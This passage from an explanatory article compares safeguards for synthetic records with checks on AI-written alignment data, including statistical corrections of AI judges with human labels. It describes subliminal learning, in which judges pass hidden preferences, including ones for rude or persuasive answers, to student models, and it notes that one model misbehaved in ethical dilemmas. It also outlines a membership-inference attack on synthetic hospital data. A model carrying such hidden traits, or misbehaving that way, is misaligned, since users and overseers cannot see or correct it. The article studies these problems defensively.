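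The effects were small. A shift of 0.035 on their scale, about what several of the successful designs produced, changes the odds between the two animals by about 7%. In some designs, the student's actual choices hardly changed. Kim and Choi didn't detect any transfer when the judge came from a different model family. But when judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, these preferences carried over to the student's answers in some cases.

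It is also unclear exactly what these students learn. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with animal-loving teachers can't distinguish a preference for owls from a general tendency to think about owls. Kim and Choi's results suggest that the general tendency plays a part, since judges told to hate an animal still passed on a preference for it in three of six designs, compared with five of six for judges told to love it.

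### Hidden information in synthetic records

Synthetic records can also contain more information than they appear to. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether an applicant was in the hospital data behind a public synthetic cancer dataset. It can compare how common people like the applicant are in the synthetic records and in similar data from the general population:

score = share of similar people in the synthetic data / share of similar people in the population

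If three in 10,000 synthetic patients resemble the applicant but one in 10,000 people in the population does, the score is 3. The generator may have produced too many similar patients because it trained on the applicant's record, even if no synthetic patient is an exact copy.

Ward, Wang and colleagues (*Synth-MIA*, 2025) ran this and other attacks on nine kinds of generator and 48 datasets. Higher-quality synthetic data leaked more about who was in the training data. The usual privacy checks, which measure how closely synthetic records resemble real ones, did a poor job of predicting which datasets leaked. Even PATE-GAN, which is meant to provide differential privacy, sometimes failed, which a large epsilon or a software error could explain. Zhao and colleagues add that people with rare combinations of traits are the most exposed, and that a model trained on synthetic text can also leak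 information about the original data.

These attacks resemble subliminal learning because in both cases someone can inspect every row, find nothing wrong, and still miss information spread across many rows. But a privacy attack reveals whose records the generator trained on, and usually someone has to look for that information. In subliminal learning, the student picks up a trait of the generator itself during ordinary training, without anyone trying to extract it.

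Differential privacy offers little protection against subliminal learning, because a teacher model's preference for cats doesn't come from any one person's record. Tests of synthetic records' accuracy would also be unlikely to reveal such a trait, because they usually train a simple classifier from scratch, which doesn't share the generator's initial weights.

In alignment training, the model that writes the data and the model trained on it often do share a starting point, because companies use their own models to write the data. In the advice experiment, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses written by Claude Sonnet 4. They chose it over the more capable Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more likely to misbehave in the dilemmas. They also gave the model an extra instruction when it wrote the responses and removed that instruction before training, as Cloud and colleagues did in their experiment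 with cats. Some of the improvement could have come through hidden patterns, though the visible ethical reasoning is a simpler explanation. Researchers could test this by asking an unrelated model to paraphrase the responses and checking whether training on the paraphrases works as well.

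## Which safeguards carry over from synthetic records?

People who work with synthetic records have five main safeguards. They test on real data, score rare groups separately, use several generators, ask the holder of the real data to check results, and correct estimates with a small real sample. Each of these safeguards has a counterpart for alignment data. Testing against real human judgments matters most, because without them nobody can tell whether the other safeguards worked. Correcting estimates with a small real sample has the best-developed theory, but adding a cheap AI judge's labels to a few hundred human labels improves the estimate little unless the judge agrees with people very closely.

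### Human judgments that no model has touched

For synthetic records, this safeguard is called "train on synthetic, test on real." The alignment version is to test the model on real users' prompts and have people judge its responses. Researchers have tried this. Lee and colleagues had people compare models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels, and McAleese and colleagues tested their critic on bugs that ChatGPT made by itself.

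Human judgments are harder to reuse than patient records. A hospital can test any survival predictor against the same records, but a preference label applies to one pair of responses, and a new model writes new responses. Old labels can test a judge or a reward model, but to test the trained model, people have to judge its new responses. Measuring a win rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 labels, or roughly $3,100 at the price Banerjee and colleagues assumed. A developer can easily afford that once, but perhaps not after every small change.

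Labels also stop being a fair test once the developer uses them to make choices. If a team rewrites a judge's instructions until it agrees with 200 human labels, its agreement on those 200 will overstate its agreement on new examples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that tools built around AI judges rarely keep separate labels for adjusting the judge and for testing it.

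### Scoring rare groups separately

Jiang and colleagues found that diagnoses were missing from synthetic hospital records by sorting the codes by frequency, which overall scores had not shown. Developers can likewise score a model separately by topic, language or type of user, and some have partly done so. For example, Sharma and colleagues measured needless refusals on chemistry questions, and Zhang and colleagues separated pairs that people disagreed about from the rest.

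Measuring a model's success rate on a rare topic can require many labels. Suppose 1% of conversations are about drug interactions. A random sample of 500 contains about five of them, and if the model does well in three, its true success rate could be from 15% to 95%. Narrowing this range to about 10 percentage points either way takes roughly 100 labeled conversations about drug interactions, and the developer would have to sample 10,000 random conversations to find that many.

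A developer can avoid much of the labeling work by searching for conversations about drug interactions, labeling 100 of them, and giving the group its true weight of 1% in the overall average. But this only works for groups the developer thinks to look for. Checking many groups also causes false alarms. If a developer checks 20 groups and each has a 5% chance of looking abnormal by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A surprising result for one group therefore needs a second sample to confirm it.

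### Several generators and judges

Van Breugel and colleagues got better models and fairer tests by producing synthetic records with 20 generators instead of one. Alignment training could similarly use several models to write the responses, several judges to label them, and a judge not used in training to score the trained model.

Some evidence supports using several models to write training data. Tülu 3, which was trained on responses from many models, gave in to users less than a version whose data came from one strong and one weak model. Using unrelated models should also make it harder for hidden traits to spread, since subliminal learning was strongest between copies of the same model.

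Yeh and Li's results with a committee of six reward models support using several judges. Deleting the preference pairs whose labels most of the six disagreed with gave the best average score on all four datasets. Reversing those labels instead was worse on all four, and much worse on two. On one safety dataset, the trained model scored 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 after deletion and 3.2 after reversal. Many of the suspect pairs had a vague prompt or two bad responses, which a new label can't fix.

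The gains weren't universal, however. On HelpSteer2, deletion helped Llama3-8B, but four other models scored the same or slightly worse.

Xia and colleagues illustrate why the final judge should be a model that wasn't used in training. They trained models partly on labels from Claude Haiku 5.5, then scored them with both Haiku and a GPT model that had played no part in training. On summaries, one of their methods raised the win rate by 4.3 points when Haiku was the judge, but not when the GPT model was.

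Several AI judges can all be wrong in the same way. Arawjo describes a scenario in which researchers combine several judges, keep a separate validation set and have two people rate a random subset. The judges reach "substantial agreement" with the people, but the researchers still report a highly significant effect that doesn't exist.

### Checks by the holder of the real data

The US Census Bureau offers a synthetic version of a household survey linked to tax and benefit records. According to the Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*, researchers write and debug their code on the synthetic file, then submit it. Staff run it on the confidential records, check that the output doesn't reveal anything about individuals, and email back the results. The service is free and can take as little as seven business days, but the Bureau limits how much output it will check for each project.

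The U.S. Census Bureau strongly urges researchers not to publish without this check. It gives the same advice for its synthetic business records. Its *Analytic Validity* explains that testing every possible relationship in advance hasn't been feasible.

In *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, Bureau researchers Stanley and Totty measured how much the check matters by comparing 94 regression estimates from the synthetic survey file with the same estimates from the confidential one.

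| Conclusion from the synthetic file | Share of estimates |
|---|---|
| Same as from the real file | 63% |
| Missed a real relationship | 33% |
| Found a relationship that isn't there | 2% |
| Found the opposite relationship | 2% |

Nearly all the errors were missed relationships, so a finding of no effect in the synthetic file is more doubtful than a finding of an effect. Results were worst when the analysis brought in outside data that the generator had never seen, where the synthetic and real estimates were almost unrelated.

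AI companies could offer a similar service. An outside researcher would develop a safety test on public or generated chats and send the code to the company, which would run it on real conversations and return only the totals. The clearest examples so far are in-house. OpenAI compared its forecasts of misbehavior with real traffic, and Anthropic measured how often its classifiers refused real requests. Outsiders such as Sheahan and Carroll have had to use old public chats.

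The Census Bureau's experience suggests that such a service takes a lot of work but can make research more honest. Staff checked and ran the code by hand, and it often broke. Stanley and Totty point out that researchers who have to finish their code before they see the real results can't easily keep adjusting it until they get the answer they want. A company has more at stake in the answer than a statistical office does, so an independent auditor might have to supervise the service.

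### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Decruyenaere and colleagues shifted the values in synthetic records to match a real average. In their aspirin example, this raised the number of intervals that contained the true effect from 8 of 15 to all 15.

The same idea can correct an AI judge. The method is called prediction-powered inference, although, as Xia and colleagues note, it builds on older methods from survey sampling. A large set of pairs gets labels from the judge alone, and a small random sample gets labels from both the judge and people. Then

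corrected share = judge's share on all pairs + (people's share − judge's share, both on the sample)

Suppose a judge prefers chatbot A in 62% of 50,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs from the same source, the judge prefers A in 61% and people prefer it in 55%. The judge overstates the preference for A by 6 points, so the corrected figure is 62 + (55 − 61) = 56%.

Suppose also that the judge and people disagree on 100 of the 500 pairs. To get the 6-point difference, the judge must have chosen A where people chose B in 65 pairs, and the reverse in 35. If we subtract the judge's verdict from people's, counting A as 1 and B as 0, the result has an average of −0.06 and a variance of 0.20 − 0.06² = 0.196. The standard error of the corrected figure is

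√(0.196 / 500 + 0.62 · 0.38 / 50,000) ≈ 0.020

or 2.0 points. Using only the 500 human labels gives 55%, with a standard error of

√(0.55 · 0.45 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. The judge's 50,000 verdicts therefore improve precision only slightly, about as much as 120 more human labels would.

The correction is still far better than trusting the judge alone. The uncorrected 95% interval would be 61.6% to 62.4%, while the corrected one is about 52% to 60%.

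The method allows for an inaccurate judge, but it assumes that the 500 pairs are a random sample from the same source as the 50,000, that the judge works the same way on both, and that the developer didn't adjust the judge to fit those 500 labels.

### How closely must the judge agree with people?

If everything else in the example stays the same, the value of the judge depends on how often it disagrees with people.

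| Disagreement on the 500 pairs | Standard error | Number of human labels that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 points | 1,250 |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 620 |
| 25% | 2.2 points | 500 |
| 30% | 2.4 points | 410 |

A judge that disagrees with human labels 25% of the time adds no precision, and above that rate the corrected estimate is less precise than one that ignores the judge. In Lee and colleagues' study, PaLM 2 disagreed with human labels on 22% of summary pairs, 31% of helpfulness pairs and 28% of harmlessness pairs. Using it as the judge would barely improve the estimate for summaries and would make the other two less precise.

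A refinement avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

estimate = 55% + λ · (62% − 61%)

A weight of 1 is the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With the best weight and a very large number of judge verdicts, the standard error is

(standard error from human labels alone) · √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example with 20% disagreement, ρ² is 0.35 and the best weight is about 0.6. The estimate becomes 55.6%, with a standard error of 1.8 points, which is what about 775 human labels would give.

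Arawjo suggests, based on simulations, that a judge is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time has a ρ² just under 0.4. The developer also has to estimate the weight from the human labels, which adds error when there are few of them, and Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also shows which combinations of error rates make a corrected judge more precise than people alone.

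The correction is still needed when agreement is very high. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding is highest when agreement is "almost perfect," probably because the judge makes too little random error to mask a small, consistent bias. If people are evenly split between chatbots A and B, and a judge matches them on 99% of 50,000 pairs but all its mistakes favor A, it will prefer A in 51% of pairs. This is 4.5 standard errors from an even split, so a false difference would look almost certain.

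Subtracting a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, without using human labels can make an LLM judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on a set of summaries where people also gave longer ones higher scores, and found that removing the effect of length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries.

### Correcting the training

Developers also use judges to create training data, and Xia and colleagues apply the same correction there. DPO training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model doesn't favor the response labeled as better. Their corrected version is

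loss on AI-labeled pairs − average of w · (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The average covers the pairs that have both labels. If the judge and the person agree, the two losses cancel. If they disagree, the pair pushes the model away from the judge's choice and toward the person's. The weight w adjusts for differences between the AI-labeled and human-labeled responses. If responses like those in a pair are twice as common in the AI-labeled data, the pair counts double.

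This weighting requires both sets to have similar prompts, and the human-labeled pairs must include every kind of response found in the AI-labeled pairs. If people labeled only short answers, no weighting can show which long ones they prefer. The method also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, although a second method in the paper does not make that assumption.

To test the method, Xia and colleagues used judges with built-in biases. These judges agreed with the correct labels only 63% to 67% of the time. A fifth of the training labels were correct ones, supplied by a sentiment classifier or Claude Haiku 5.5 instead of people. The table shows how often the trained models beat the starting model (for film reviews) or reference responses (for the other tasks).

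| Task | Scored by | Labels mixed without correction | Labels corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sentiment classifier | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Haiku | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries | GPT | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue | Haiku | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue | GPT | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The correction closes between 29% and 55% of the gap between mixed and fully correct labels. The dialogue gains of 2.6 and 1.6 points are close to each figure's 1.9-point margin of error, which doesn't include variation between training runs. For summaries, the correction with 10% correct labels worked about as well as mixing in 30% without it, or slightly better, depending on the judge.

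The main experiments don't include a model trained only on the correct fifth of the labels. We need that comparison to know whether the biased labels helped at all, since in the chatbot example a judge with 63% agreement would make the simple estimate worse. One result suggests that much of the benefit came from the correct labels. When Xia and colleagues added a term to their second method that used only those labels, its win rate on summaries, as scored by Haiku, rose from 69.8% to 75.8%. But the change also weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which could explain part of the gain.

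### When nobody has judged the new model yet

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) shows how developers can use human votes on earlier models to evaluate a new model before people have compared it with others.

Suppose people and a judge have both evaluated 19 earlier models, and the judge's win rates were too high by between 1 and 7 points. If the judge gives a new model 60%, its win rate among people is probably between 53% and 59%. This range has at least a 90% chance of being right. With fewer than 19 earlier models, the method can't give a 90% interval.

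The key assumption is exchangeability, which means the new model is like another random draw from the same group as the earlier ones. The judge's error on the new model is then equally likely to hold any rank among the 20 errors. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the lowest and a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest, so it has a 90% chance of falling in between.

Tan and Zrnic tested this on 280,737 comparisons from Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They treated each of 73 models in turn as the new one, using a reward model as the judge. Intervals computed as if the judge's votes were human votes should have contained the human win rate for 90% of models, but did so for only 19%. The corrected intervals contained it for 92% and were typically 3.2 points wide. A version that also allows for chance in the human votes contained it for every model but was about twice as wide.

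Corrected intervals can be too wide to be useful when the generator is poor. In another test, GPT-3.5 imitated survey respondents rating social and political groups from 0 to 100. The uncorrected intervals contained the real average in 3% of cases. The corrected intervals contained it in 97%, but they were typically 30 points wide.

Alignment training could also break the exchangeability assumption. If the developer trained the new model to score well with this judge but didn't train the earlier models that way, the judge will probably overrate the new model by more than it overrated the others. Tan and Zrnic show that the guarantee weakens as the new case differs more from the old ones, and that giving more weight to similar cases can help. But the guarantee is an average over many models, so it can't rule out a large error for any one of them.

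### What a correction can't fix

A correction moves the judge's results toward the human labels, including their mistakes. If annotators miss a bug that the judge found, the correction counts the judge as wrong. More human labels make the estimate more precise but won't remove a mistake that most annotators make.

An average correction can also be badly wrong for a rare group. Suppose the judge overrates A by 4 points on 95% of questions and by 44 points on the other 5%. The average is the same 6 points as before, but subtracting 6 points leaves an error of 38 points for the rare group. Only about 25 of the 500 human-labeled pairs would come from that group, too few to measure the judge's error on it well.

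Correcting an average does not correct the individual labels. If the judge disagrees with people on 20% of 50,000 pairs, about 10,000 pairs still have a label that people would reject. A developer can use the 500 human labels to estimate roughly how many pairs are mislabeled, but not to identify all of them. To fix them, the developer could start by having people check the pairs on which several judges disagree, though this would miss any mistakes that all the judges share.
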